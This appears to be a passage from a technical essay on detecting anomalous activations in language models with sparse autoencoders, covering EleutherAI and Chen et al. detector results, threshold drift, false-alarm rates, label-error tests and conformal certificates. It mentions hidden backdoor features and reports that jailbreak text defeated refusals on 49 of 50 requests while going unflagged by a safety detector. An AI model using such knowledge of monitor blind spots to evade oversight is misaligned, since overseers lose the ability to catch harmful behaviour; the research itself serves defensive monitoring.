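The same scores worked better on Mistral, with 0.816 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.846 for the local outlier factor. EleutherAI's *MAD Research Update 2* attributes the gap to the average activation vectors for the two kinds of name, which were closer together in Llama. Detectors also improved when given unlabelled test data as well as trusted data. One such method, which finds directions in which the test data varies more than the trusted data, averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. An operator could use such methods to review a batch of inputs afterwards, but not to judge each input as it arrives.

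### What the comparison suggests about combinations

Counting never-seen features and using a diagonal covariance both ignore which features fire together, yet both came within about 0.01 of Mahalanobis distance with a full covariance matrix. The AUROCs of the new-feature count and of Mahalanobis distance had a correlation of 0.99. These results could be taken to mean that statistics on combinations add almost nothing.

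I think that conclusion is too strong. Each point in the correlation is one dataset at one layer, so 0.99 means that the two scores succeeded and failed on the same datasets. They may still have flagged different inputs within a dataset. Any two detectors that are nearly perfect on arithmetic and close to chance elsewhere will have a high correlation of this kind, and results so near the maximum or chance leave little room for differences between the detectors to appear.

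The comparison also changes two things at once, because the full covariance matrix describes raw activations, while the scores without pair statistics describe SAE features. A cleaner test would have compared full and diagonal covariances on the same vectors. The SAEs came from the original Llama, before fine-tuning, so their dictionaries may have lacked a feature for the faulty mode.

More fundamentally, the faulty mode may not involve an unusual combination. If fine-tuning created a single direction for Bob-like names, any detector that responds to movement along it would succeed. The link between performance and the distance between the two averages fits this. Detectors also did about as well on questions where the faulty rule happened to give the right answer (0.750 for Mahalanobis distance on Llama) as on those where it didn't (0.712). They were responding to the context, and nobody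 measured whether any feature in it was falsely active.

### Clusters and masks for detecting unsafe inputs

Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, applied the same idea to harmful content. They wanted a detector that learns only from safe examples and so doesn't depend on a list of known harms. They observed that similar inputs tend to share most of their active SAE features. Normal activity within a group of similar inputs should therefore occupy few dimensions, and a modest amount of data should be enough to describe it.

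For each language model they trained an SAE with 16,384 features on about 206,000 activation vectors, one from the last token of each response to a safe input. Their simpler detector works as follows:

1. Convert the activation vectors of the safe inputs into SAE features.
2. Sort these into 50 to 200 clusters with k-means, which repeatedly assigns each input to the nearest cluster average and then recalculates the averages.
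3. Count how often each feature fires across all the safe data, and keep only the most frequent 25 to 400, depending on the model. This list is the *global mask*.
4. Convert a new input into SAE features and find the nearest cluster average, using all the features.
5. Add up the differences between the input and that average over the features in the mask.
6. Flag the input if the total exceeds a threshold.

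If $M$ is the mask and $\mu_c$ the average of the nearest cluster, the anomaly score is

$$s(x) = \sum_{j \in M} |z_j - \mu_{c,j}| .$$

Like the components of a mixture, the clusters make the score depend partly on which features are active together. If one cluster has A and B active at strength 1 and another has C and D, an input with A and C scores 2, while an input with A and B scores 0. The clusters capture combinations only coarsely, because 200 averages can't represent the combinations of thousands of features.

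The mask also limits the score to common features, keeping at most 2.4 percent of the dictionary and only 0.15 percent for Gemma. A rare feature can affect which cluster an input joins, but its activation adds nothing to the score. Dropping rare features is reasonable because 206,000 vectors provide almost no information about how pairs of them behave. But a detector with this mask can't directly detect when two rare features fire together.

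The second method learns a separate mask for each cluster, choosing the features that best reconstruct the cluster's safe activation vectors. On four of the six models, it also adjusts the SAE slightly for each cluster. The anomaly score is the reconstruction error. Restricting the dictionary makes this error sensitive to combinations of features. If a cluster's mask contains A and B but not C, the SAE can't accurately reconstruct an input with A and C, even though both features are in its full dictionary.

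### Results on six language models

Chen and colleagues tested the detectors on toxic language, requests for harmful content and attacks designed to make a model comply with such requests. The safe training data included harmless examples from the same sources, which makes it harder for a detector to succeed by recognising the source alone. Each cell in the table gives the AUROC, then the share of unsafe inputs caught at a 5 percent false-positive rate, both averaged over the three types of unsafe input.

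| Model | Global mask | Learned masks | Gaussian mixture, raw activations | Mahalanobis, raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 8B | 0.914 (68%) | 0.896 (69%) | 0.881 (66%) | 0.892 (46%) |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 (46%) | 0.912 (45%) | 0.906 (38%) | 0.913 (41%) |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 (43%) | 0.917 (58%) | 0.942 (64%) | 0.914 (46%) |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 (54%) | 0.919 (72%) | 0.925 (73%) | 0.843 (42%) |
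| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 (26%) | 0.904 (64%) | 0.861 (62%) | 0.901 (64%) |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 (29%) | 0.794 (36%) | 0.780 (34%) | 0.756 (26%) |

No method performed best on every model. The AUROCs for the five larger models look respectable, but the shares of unsafe inputs caught are much weaker. On Gemma, the global mask had an AUROC of 0.856 but caught only about a quarter of the unsafe inputs. A simple classifier trained on labelled unsafe examples had AUROCs of 0.972 to 0.993 and caught 88 to 96 percent.

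These results are probably somewhat optimistic. Chen and colleagues chose each method's settings by AUROC, which requires unsafe examples, and the choice can matter a lot. With the mask size fixed, the detector for Ministral scored 0.914 with 50 clusters but 0.767 with 25 and 0.768 with 100. The layer also matters. On the attacks alone, the detector for Llama scored 0.956 at layer 25, the layer used in the main results, and 0.799 at layer 24. Chen and colleagues picked the layers by a rule of thumb rather than by AUROC, but someone with only safe data couldn't tell a good layer from a bad one.

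### Why masks and strengths matter

Averaged over the five larger models, the variants compare as follows.

| Variant | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Learned mask for each cluster, reconstruction error | 0.909 |
| Global frequency mask | 0.904 |
| Gaussian mixture on raw activations | 0.903 |
| Mahalanobis on raw activations | 0.893 |
| No mask | 0.860 |
| Separate frequency mask for each cluster | 0.790 |

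The value for no mask is the average of the best results Chen and colleagues found for each model. Nearly all of the mask's benefit came from GPT-oss and Gemma, where it raised the AUROC by 0.119 and 0.090. It changed the AUROC by 0.01 or less on the other three models. On GPT-oss and Gemma, the thousands of rarer features seem to have contributed mostly noise. The best mask for Gemma had just 25 features.

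Separate frequency masks may perform worse because each one keeps the features that fire most often within one cluster. This excludes features that are common elsewhere but unusual in that cluster, which the global mask includes. If that explains the drop from 0.904 to 0.790, it would be evidence that common features carry information when they fire in unusual combinations. The drop could also have another cause, such as scores that aren't comparable between clusters with different masks.

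Another analysis supports the more mundane explanation. For each cluster, Chen and colleagues listed the masked features that fired on more than half of the safe inputs and those that fired on more than half of the unsafe inputs. They then divided the number of features on both lists by the number on at least one. The median was at least 0.94 for every model, so safe and unsafe inputs in the same cluster typically activated almost the same common features, but at different strengths. A detector that recorded only which of these features were active would have had little information for distinguishing safe inputs from unsafe ones.

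The analysis doesn't rule out that combinations matter. A feature that fires on a tenth of the unsafe inputs and none of the safe ones wouldn't appear on either list, and the analysis didn't consider features outside the mask. The scoring experiments also don't include a rule that uses only the pattern of active features, so there is no direct measurement of how useful that pattern is.

The most direct evidence on pair statistics comes from another experiment, in which Chen and colleagues replaced the sum of differences in step 5 with a Mahalanobis distance. This distance accounts for how features vary together, and they calculated it separately in each cluster from the same masked features. The average AUROC over the five larger models fell from 0.876 to 0.830, and the detector did worse on three of the five. (The 0.876 is below 0.904 because this experiment tried fewer mask sizes.)

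They attribute the fall to badly estimated covariance matrices, since each cluster had only a few tens of safe inputs for every feature in the mask. On most models, they got their best results by adding a constant to the variances, using the largest value they tried, which reduces the influence of the covariances. This supports their explanation, but Mahalanobis distance also rescales every feature by its variance, and that could have caused the fall instead. Testing a diagonal version, which uses the variances but ignores the covariances, would have separated the two effects.

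The Gaussian mixture did slightly better than Mahalanobis distance on raw activations, even though its components had diagonal covariances and so contained no pair statistics. Its 10 to 100 components could still represent which activations belong together. Sorting normal data into clusters may therefore be a more efficient way to learn about combinations than estimating millions of covariances. In the models where Chen and colleagues measured this, only about 20 to 40 dimensions captured 90 percent of the variation in each cluster. They also derive a bound on how much safe data the global-mask method needs, under assumptions about the clusters.

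### Harmless inputs of an unfamiliar kind

The tests described so far in both studies used normal inputs that were fairly similar to the training data. Chen and colleagues then added two harmless datasets that the detector hadn't encountered, one of everyday descriptions to complete and one of ordinary requests for help. The global-mask detector's AUROC was between 0.265 and 0.750. On three of the six models it was below 0.5, so the detector tended to give the harmless inputs higher anomaly scores than the unsafe ones. A threshold that flagged 5 percent of the familiar safe inputs flagged between 12 and 92 percent of the new harmless ones.

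Benign novelty may not explain the whole fall, because this test also pooled all the unsafe inputs instead of averaging over the three types. At the same 5 percent false-positive rate on familiar inputs, the Qwen3 detector caught 43 percent of the unsafe inputs in the main results but almost none of the pooled ones. Unequal group sizes could account for this only if one type made up nearly the entire pool, and the reported results don't explain the gap.

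To repair the detector, Chen and colleagues rescaled its scores with a small labelled sample. They used 1 percent of the unsafe inputs and 1 percent of the new harmless ones, about 3,100 and 540 examples, along with half of the safe inputs they had held back from training. For each cluster $c$ they fitted

$$g(x) = a_c\, s(x) + b_c ,$$

and used $g$ as the new score. Applying the same positive $a$ and the same $b$ everywhere would leave the ranking of inputs unchanged. Letting them differ between clusters can move a whole cluster up or down. After this step, the AUROC was between 0.962 and 0.990 for the two cluster methods, and the false-positive rate on the new harmless inputs was at most 4.1 percent.

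The repair works because unsafe inputs and new harmless inputs gathered in different clusters. On every model, two to nine clusters contained half of the unsafe inputs, one to three contained half of the harmless ones, and no cluster was in both sets. The fitted values can therefore separate the two groups largely by recording which clusters are dangerous. This is useful, but the method now needs examples of harm, which a detector of unusual activity was meant to avoid. The repair was also tested on the same two harmless datasets that supplied the labels. Harmless inputs on a third unfamiliar subject might fall into another cluster, with no labels to correct their scores.

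A low score also offers little protection against an attacker. In another experiment, an existing method for writing text that stops a model from refusing succeeded on 49 of 50 harmful requests to Llama 3 8B. The global-mask detector flagged none of them, even though the text wasn't written to evade it.

### Whether detection has to undo superposition

In a 2023 online discussion, researchers disagreed about whether anyone could build a reliable anomaly detector without first recovering a network's true features from superposition. *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* (Henighan, Carter and colleagues, 2023), a study of toy models by Anthropic researchers, prompted the discussion. It found that small networks sometimes store individual training examples in superposition, while larger datasets lead them to store general features. When Adam Jermyn repeated some of the training examples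 in a follow-up, the networks stored both.

One participant in the discussion of *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent* treated Jermyn's network as a stand-in for a model with a backdoor, a hidden feature that triggers bad behaviour. A detector must distinguish an active backdoor feature from an unusual combination of ordinary features that points in the same direction. The participant argued that any method that can do this has in effect undone superposition, because knowing when each feature fires makes it easy to learn the features.

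Another participant replied that a detector's task is easier because it only has to establish that something atypical has fired, without identifying the feature or its direction. One might do this by finding an explanation of how activations vary on normal data and checking whether it also applies to the new input.

For the kinds of anomaly in these experiments, the evidence favours the second view. Detectors that used raw activations did about as well as those that used SAE features, scoring 0.741 against 0.737 in EleutherAI's tests and 0.903 against 0.909 in those of Chen and colleagues. SAE features did help one weaker method, based on distances to cluster centres, raising its score from 0.692 to 0.806. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update* also describes more elaborate detectors that estimate how much each part of the network affects the answer, but none reliably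 beat methods that use only activations.

The argument that detection amounts to undoing superposition also seems too broad. It holds for a detector that reports on every feature separately, but a single alarm for the whole vector provides far less information, and rebuilding thousands of feature directions from it would take a great deal of further work.

But as far as anyone measured, the tests of faulty rules and unsafe text didn't include the difficult case that started the argument, in which two inputs produce exactly the same activation vector at a layer, as in the pentagon. Every density model on that layer must give both inputs the same score. An SAE there can't separate them either, so undoing the superposition would require information from elsewhere, such as an earlier layer in which the features don't yet overlap.

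The proposal examined here also requires checking individual labels, not just flagging unusual inputs. A user deciding whether to trust the label "instructions for making a weapon" needs to know whether that feature is falsely active. A high Mahalanobis distance on raw activations can't show this, because it applies equally to every label on the input. A density model could still use little compute to select inputs for closer examination. The leak calculation described earlier could then help decide which of their labels to doubt.

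## Setting the alarm and testing whether it marks interference

Turning an anomaly score into an alarm requires a threshold, which is usually set using only normal data. The operator scores $m$ normal inputs that were not used to build the record and picks the score that only a share $q$ of them exceed. If $q$ is 5 percent, about 5 percent of similar inputs should raise a false alarm. The inputs have to be held out because the record fits its own data too well. For example, a token that was included in the pair counts can't contain an unseen pair, so a threshold based on such tokens would be far too low.

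Chen and colleagues derive a guarantee for this step, although their experiments didn't include it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true false-positive rate is at most

$$q + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

With 10,000 held-out inputs and 95 percent confidence, an alarm set to fire on 5 percent of inputs could fire on as many as 6.4 percent. For a target of 0.1 percent, the upper bound is 1.5 percent, which is too loose to be useful. A direct calculation gives a tighter bound, but the threshold would still depend on only the ten highest-scoring inputs, so the true rate could easily be a third higher or lower than intended.

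### Why the threshold drifts

The guarantee assumes that future inputs come from the same distribution as the held-out ones, but users' inputs don't. Even without any new topics, a change in the mix of familiar ones can greatly change the false-positive rate, because the rate can differ widely between topics. On Llama 3 8B, the threshold that flagged 5 percent of safe inputs overall flagged none in 71 of the 98 clusters that Chen and colleagues examined, and more than half in seven others.

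Suppose 6 percent of an operator's traffic concerns topics on which the detector flags 60 percent of normal inputs, and it flags 1.5 percent of normal inputs on other topics. The overall false-positive rate is 5 percent. If the first group grows to 30 percent of traffic, the rate rises to 19 percent, even though every topic was in the held-out data. The rate can be higher still on topics that weren't in that data. On new harmless datasets, it ranged from 12 to 92 percent.

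The text around a user's message may also affect the score. *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applied six kinds of change to 1,000 English prompts, some to the surrounding context or presentation and others to punctuation or individual words. Across 27 public SAEs, for models from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, the changes shifted which features responded, in similar ways across prompts. Rewriting the standing instructions that begin every conversation could therefore shift all users' scores at once, so an operator who does this should probably set the threshold again.

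Separate thresholds for each topic would help when the mix of topics changes, but they need more data. If 200,000 held-out inputs fall into 100 equal clusters, each cluster has 2,000 inputs, and a 0.1 percent threshold is set using only two of them. Resetting the threshold on recent traffic is easier, but any problems in that traffic then count as normal. Chen and colleagues also warn that an operator tired of false alarms may loosen the threshold, which lets more unsafe inputs through.

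How much drift an operator can tolerate depends on what happens after an alarm. In *Beyond Interpretability* (2025), an image classifier uses SAE features to adjust its representation of an image. The adjustment can do harm on unfamiliar kinds of image, so the method skips it when the SAE's reconstruction error exceeds a threshold set using unlabelled images. A false alarm there only loses the benefit of the adjustment, which is much less serious than sending a conversation to a human reviewer unnecessarily.

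### Most alarms can be false

On Llama 3 8B, the simpler detector of Chen and colleagues caught 45.7 percent of unsafe inputs at a false-positive rate of 5 percent. If one input in 1,000 is unsafe, the detector would catch 457 of the 1,000 unsafe inputs in a million. It would also flag 49,950 of the 999,000 safe ones, so fewer than 1 percent of its alarms would be correct.

| Anomalies per million inputs | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
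|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 457 | 49,950 | 0.9% |
| 10,000 | 4,570 | 49,500 | 8.5% |
| 100,000 | 45,700 | 45,000 | 50% |

An alarm from this detector multiplies the odds that an input is anomalous by 0.457/0.05, or about 9. If anomalies are very rare, though, most alarms will still be false. For half the alarms to be correct when one input in 1,000 is anomalous, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.05 percent while the detection rate stayed the same.

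These figures describe unsafe inputs. Nobody knows the corresponding base rate for interference in a language model, and it could be much higher. In the earlier example with random directions, each token had about 11 false activations among 111 active features. If that were typical, an alarm for the whole token would always be correct but wouldn't be useful, because a user would still have to find out which of the 111 labels were wrong. The alarm would have to apply to individual labels.

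Scoring every token also makes false alarms likely in long answers. If tokens are independent and each has a 0.1 percent false-positive rate, a normal 1,000-token answer has a $1 - 0.999^{1000}$, or 63 percent, chance of raising at least one false alarm. To lower that chance to 1 percent, the rate per token would have to be about 1 in 100,000.

Real tokens are correlated, which usually lowers the share of answers that raise a false alarm. If false alarms come in runs of 20 tokens, because a passage stays on an odd subject, an answer contains an average of 0.05 runs, and about 5 percent of answers raise an alarm. If all the tokens in an answer are flagged together, the share is 0.1 percent. The average is one flagged token per answer in both cases, as it is when tokens are independent.

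An operator can avoid guessing at the correlation by taking the highest token score in each held-out answer and setting the threshold on those maximums. Each answer then counts as one observation, so 10,000 tokens from ten answers give only ten observations. Longer answers have more chances to produce a high score, so the held-out answers should be about as long as the ones the detector will be used on.

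### A test with wrong labels as the outcome

A well-chosen threshold doesn't establish what an alarm means. The proposal concerns whether a feature's label is wrong, which is most naturally judged one activation at a time. An activation is one feature that reads as active on one token, and it is an error if the labelled property is absent. *Label precision* is the share of activations on which the property is present. If the proposal is right, label precision is lower when the active features form a rare combination.

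A label can pass this test while being too vague to be useful. "English text", for example, would be correct on nearly every activation of nearly every feature. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", and notes that a label covering every instance of "stop" still gets a high interpretability score. That label would have perfect precision in this test, since "stop" is always present when the feature fires. A fair test therefore needs labels specific enough to be false on most inputs, and experimenters should check this before collecting results.

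The test also requires ground truth about whether the property is present, and every available source of it has a serious weakness.

### Known features and withheld combinations

The experimenter decides which features are active in artificial data, so no judgement is necessary. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) provides such data at a realistic scale, with 16,384 features in 768 dimensions and about 34 active at a time. The features are correlated and form a hierarchy, in which a feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only when "dog" does. The benchmark matches each SAE feature to the true feature with the most similar direction and measures how often the two fire together.

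The feature hierarchy also makes it easy to create rare combinations. Features with the same parent, such as "dog" and "bird", never fire together in the standard data. An experimenter could train an SAE on that data, allow these pairs in the test inputs, and count the false activations when both features fire. Since the software allows changes to any part of the data, this may be the easiest useful experiment for the proposal.

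It would test only the SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso start from random directions and push them apart without regard to which features occur together. Their data therefore can't resolve the main uncertainty in the proposal, which is whether a trained network places more interference on rare combinations. Toy networks learn their own directions, but it is unclear how far results from them carry over.

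It can also be unclear which true feature an SAE feature matches. *Detecting Temporal Concepts in Video Transformers via a No-False-Positives Test* (2026) planted five known concepts in artificial data and examined eight SAE features that its test flagged. Each feature's highest cosine with a planted direction was only between 0.57 and 0.76, and most of the features mixed several concepts. One had a cosine of 0.61 with velocity along one axis and 0.44 with direction of motion. If that feature fires when only the direction of motion has changed, whether the activation is false depends on which label someone gave the feature.

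Training two models directly tests whether unfamiliar combinations cause false activations. The experimenter chooses two concepts and removes every text that combines them from only one model's training data. Both models then read the same new texts containing the pair. Because the inputs are identical, any difference in false activations should come from familiarity. The SCAN experiments did a small version of this by withholding commands from training, although the outcome there was a wrong answer, not a false activation.

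The compute required limits this design to fairly small models. Two networks trained on identical data can arrange their features differently, so the experimenter needs several training runs in each condition to tell the effect of the missing combination from chance. Each model also needs its own SAE and labels. It is also hard to remove a combination completely from natural text, because a text can imply a concept without naming it.

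### Removing features and asking judges

Another approach starts from a suspicious activation in an existing model and removes the other active features to see whether it disappears. The simplest version subtracts feature $i$'s contribution $z_i d_i$ from the activation vector and reads feature $T$ again. Before the ReLU, the reading changes from $u_T \cdot h + b_T$ to

$$u_T \cdot (h - z_i d_i) + b_T = (u_T \cdot h + b_T) - z_i\,(u_T \cdot d_i).$$

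The change equals the leak from $i$ into $T$ that the leak score already calculates, so the experiment would only confirm the arithmetic. It would provide independent evidence if the experimenter removed the features at an earlier layer, or deleted the words that activate them, and then ran the model again.

Even then, an activation that disappears may have been correct. For example, deleting "dog" from a sentence should switch off a feature labelled "animal". Removal shows what an activation depends on, so someone also has to decide whether the labelled property was present in the original input.

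| | Activation disappears | Activation remains |
|---|---|---|
| Property absent | Probably interference | Probably a poor label or a badly drawn feature |
| Property present | Depends on real evidence, or on helpful interference | Label is correct |

The experimenter should measure the feature's reading rather than the model's behaviour, because a feature can match a property closely without visibly affecting the output. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small models on artificial languages whose rules they knew exactly. One SAE feature fired only when an arithmetic expression needed exactly one more part to be complete. They fixed it at its largest value, at zero and at the negative of its largest value, and the model still wrote the correct number of parts in all four examples they show. Another feature closely matched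 adjectives, but it also had no visible effect on the output.

A person or a language model can judge ordinary text from any model. The judge sees the text and the label, but not whether the alarm went off, and decides whether the property it describes is present at the marked token. The usual automatic check, which *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) also uses, scores how well a label predicts where its feature fires, so it doesn't identify the activations for which the label is wrong.

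The judge's mistakes distort the result. Suppose labels are wrong on 10 percent of flagged activations and 5 percent of unflagged ones, and the judge gives the wrong verdict 10 percent of the time. The measured error rates are then 18 and 14 percent, so a twofold difference looks much smaller. A judge that is less accurate on unusual texts is a worse problem, because it would report more errors on flagged inputs even if the labels were equally accurate on flagged and unflagged ones.

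Human annotations made in advance have similar faults. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) matched SAE features to labelled attributes of bird photographs and found that some failures came from incorrect annotations and others from the rarity of an attribute. For example, few birds in the collection have purple underparts, and none of the four images retrieved through the features matched to that attribute showed it. The proposal most needs good ground truth for rare properties.

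Combining the methods would address some of these gaps. Researchers can use artificial data and paired training runs to determine whether rarity causes errors, and use judges to estimate how often errors occur in a model people use.

### The comparison and its baselines

Suppose that 20 percent of weak activations and 2 percent of strong ones have a wrong label, whether or not the combination of features is rare. If 80 percent of the activations on flagged inputs are weak, against 20 percent on unflagged ones, the error rate is 16.4 percent on flagged inputs and 5.6 percent on unflagged ones. The rate is nearly three times as high on flagged inputs only because more of their activations are weak.

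The experimenter should therefore compare flagged and unflagged activations of the same feature at about the same strength, and on tokens with about the same number of active features. If $b$ stands for one such group, $w_b$ for its share of the sample, and $e_b$ for the error rate within it, the effect of the alarm is

$$\Delta = \sum_b w_b \left( e_b^{\text{flagged}} - e_b^{\text{unflagged}} \right).$$

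A positive $\Delta$ would support the proposal, but a simpler warning might do just as well. There are at least three to beat:

- **Activation strength.** Weak activations are the easiest for interference to produce, and checking strength needs no record at all.
- **Rarity of single features.** Rare features have less reliable labels for reasons unrelated to interference, and detectors that ignored combinations often performed as well as ones that used them.
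- **Predicted leak.** The overlaps between directions predict which features will receive interference, whether or not the combination is familiar. The angle score of Lu and colleagues ranked failures to some extent without using any frequencies.

A reasonable procedure is to predict label errors from all three, then add the combination's rarity as another predictor. If the predictions on held-out activations don't improve, the record of joint firing isn't worth building for this purpose.

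The number of judgements needed depends on how small a difference in error rates the experimenter wants to detect. Distinguishing an error rate of 10 percent from one of 5 percent takes about 435 judged activations in each group, with the usual 80 percent chance of finding a real difference. Distinguishing 5 percent from 4 percent takes about 6,700 in each group. Both numbers apply to independent activations, so a sample with many activations from the same document would have to be larger.

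### Label error against the share accepted

A user who relies on labels wants to know how many errors will remain after rejecting the suspicious activations. To measure this, the experimenter sorts the judged activations from least to most suspicious, accepts the first share $c$ of them, and calculates the error rate among those accepted. Repeating this for every $c$ gives a curve. At $c = 1$, every activation is accepted, so all scores give the same overall error rate. As $c$ falls below 1, the error rate drops quickly if the score is good and stays flat if it is useless.

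The table shows an invented example with 1,000 activations, 80 of which have a wrong label.

| Share accepted | Random score | Moderately good score | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8.0% | 8.0% | 8.0% |
| 95% | 8.0% | 5.3% | 3.2% |
| 90% | 8.0% | 4.4% | 0% |
| 50% | 8.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

With the moderately good score, rejecting a tenth of the activations removes half the errors. To get the error rate down to 2 percent, the user has to reject half of the activations, most of which were correct. The curve shows this tradeoff, while an AUROC does not. The curve also depends on the base rate, so the activations should come from a realistic mix of inputs. If the experimenter had selected unusual inputs for half the test set, the curve would describe a situation that users rarely encounter.

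Lu and colleagues plot something similar for wrong answers. They start with the concept combinations whose angles suggest the most interference, add safer ones step by step, and track the model's accuracy on the growing set. The same calculation could produce a curve for feature labels if it measured a different outcome. Plotting strength, single-feature rarity, predicted leak and combination rarity on one graph would show whether combination rarity adds anything to the other three.

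### Evidence on unfamiliar data

Four searches of arXiv found no study that compared label errors with how rarely the active features fire together. The searches didn't cover blogs or forums, where some interpretability research appears first, so such a study may exist. The closest published work examines how reliable SAE features remain when the data changes, usually without recording which combinations are rare.

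The experiment on 400 images described at the start comes closest to testing labels, but it couldn't distinguish interference from labels that were too narrow.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested whether classifiers built on SAE features keep working when the inputs change. The researchers trained classifiers on ordinary text and tested them on eight shifted datasets, with 300 examples each. Some of these were in another language, and others altered people's names or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE classifiers often transferred less well than logistic regression on the model's raw activations, possibly because the features tracked their properties less reliably on the new inputs. The test compared classifiers, so it doesn't show what share of activations had a wrong label.

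In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) used artificial data with 70 known features to compare which SAE features fired for each true feature alone and which fired for two together. With a wide enough SAE, a pair activated nearly all the SAE features that its two members activated separately, and few extra ones. The extra ones would include any false activations, so this is mildly reassuring about pairs, but the result doesn't separate familiar pairs from unfamiliar ones.

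Results on real text were less orderly. Bolik and colleagues wrote 200 series of phrases that began with a noun and added up to five adjectives, such as "shovel" and "yellow shovel", and ran them through a small Gemma 3 model. A yellow shovel is still a shovel, so the features for the noun should stay on, but the set of active features changed much more than human judgements of the change in meaning would suggest. Their measure counts features that switch off, so it is evidence about missed features, not false activations. The result suggests that a feature's label can become unreliable after an ordinary change to the input.

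A feature can also keep firing as before while its role in the model changes. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, tested SAEs on newer web text, financial filings and prompts designed to make a model state falsehoods. They adjusted only the directions $d_k$ that rebuild the activation vector and left the reading directions unchanged. They measured how much the model's preferred output weakened when they removed the 32 most important features. For GPT-2 on financial filings, the normalised drop was 0.667 with the original directions and 0.809 with the adjusted ones. For Llama 3.1 8B on the prompts designed to elicit falsehoods, the drop rose only from 0.789 to 0.794.

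The gain on GPT-2 suggests that the original directions no longer matched what the model was using, though refitting them to the new data might have helped somewhat even without a shift. In one example, adjusting the directions reversed the explanation. For a prompt that should continue with "American", Lim and colleagues took the three most important features from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts a layer's output from its input. With the original directions, the three features together appeared to favour unrelated words over nationalities by 0.55. With the adjusted directions, they favoured nationalities by 1.39. The same features fired at the same strengths with both sets of directions, so no detector based on which features fire together could have distinguished the two explanations.

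## Whether a quiet detector can certify a feature label

A user who reviews a million conversations can't check every label by hand and would like to rely on a label whenever no alarm sounds. That requires a *certificate*, a guarantee that on a named set of inputs, when feature T reads as active and the detector is quiet, T's label is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. If $D$ is the distribution those inputs come from, the certificate asserts that

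$$P_D(\text{label wrong} \mid T \text{ active, no alarm}) \le \varepsilon .$$

For example, one might certify that in English customer-service conversations, the label "asks for a refund" is wrong on at most 0.1 percent of the activations that raise no alarm.

A detector can be useful even if its silence doesn't certify a label. Users can trust a label less after an alarm without trusting it more when there is none. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* describes this weaker use, in which an alarm leads someone to investigate or discard an input. It concludes that such methods may suit low-stakes applications but probably need to improve before they are used in high-stakes ones.

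A certificate demands much more. Let $\pi$ be the share of T's activations with a wrong label, $d$ the share of those that raise an alarm, and $f$ the share of correct activations that do. The error rate that remains among quiet activations is

$$\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d) + (1-\pi)(1-f)} .$$

If labels are wrong on 8 percent of activations, a detector with $d$ = 50 percent and $f$ = 5 percent reduces this to 4.4 percent. To reach 0.1 percent, it would have to catch 98.9 percent of the errors. But if labels are wrong on only 0.05 percent of activations, a detector that never fires also meets the 0.1 percent target. A valid certificate is therefore evidence that the detector works only if the error rate without the detector was above the target.

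### Checking a sample of quiet cases

The simplest way to support a certificate is to draw a random sample of quiet activations from the named set and have someone check each label. By the rule of three, finding no errors in 3,000 independent checks means the error rate is at most about 0.1 percent, with 95 percent confidence. A few errors would raise that upper bound, but the result would still be useful.

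| Wrong labels found in 3,000 checks | Upper limit on the error rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.16% |
| 3 | 0.26% |
| 10 | 0.57% |

This method needs no theory of interference or assumptions about how the detector works, but it does need accurate checks. If the judge notices only half of the wrong labels, the limit for a clean sample doubles to 0.2 percent. If the judge wrongly rejects 1 percent of correct labels, a perfect set of labels will appear to contain about 30 errors, so someone has to re-examine every rejection.

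The operator also has to fix the threshold before drawing the sample. Trying twenty thresholds and reporting the one with no errors would invalidate the 95 percent figure, although testing the chosen threshold on a fresh sample would fix the problem.

A sample pooled over many features certifies very little about any one of them. With 16,384 features, 3,000 checks average fewer than one per label, and a rare feature's label could be wrong every time without appearing in the sample. Giving each label its own 3,000 checks would take 49 million checks. Certifying only the few labels that matter most is more realistic, but a feature that fires 2.4 times per million tokens needs 1.25 billion tokens to produce 3,000 activations.

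The limit applies only to the distribution the operator sampled. Suppose T's label is always wrong on one subject, which accounts for 1 in 10,000 of T's quiet activations. There is a 74 percent chance that none of the 3,000 checks involves that subject. The certificate would still be correct, because the overall error rate is 0.01 percent. If the subject later grows to 5 percent of quiet activations, the error rate rises to 5 percent, fifty times the certified limit, without triggering the detector.

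### Conformal guarantees

*Conformal* methods turn any score into a statement with a guaranteed error rate by comparing a new case with a set of reference cases. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, apply the idea to anomaly detection. With $n$ held-out normal inputs $x_1, \dots, x_n$ and an anomaly score $s$, the p-value of a new input $x$ is

$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(x_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1} .$$

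If four of 999 reference inputs score at least as high as the new input, the p-value is 0.005. When the new input is of the same kind as the reference inputs, its score is equally likely to have any of the 1,000 ranks, so an alarm for p-values of 0.01 or less will go off on at most 1 percent of normal inputs.

The argument relies on *exchangeability*, which means that every ordering of the $n+1$ inputs is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) shows that conformal prediction amounts to testing this one assumption on the reference data and the new case together. New topics and changes in the mix of users' requests violate exchangeability.

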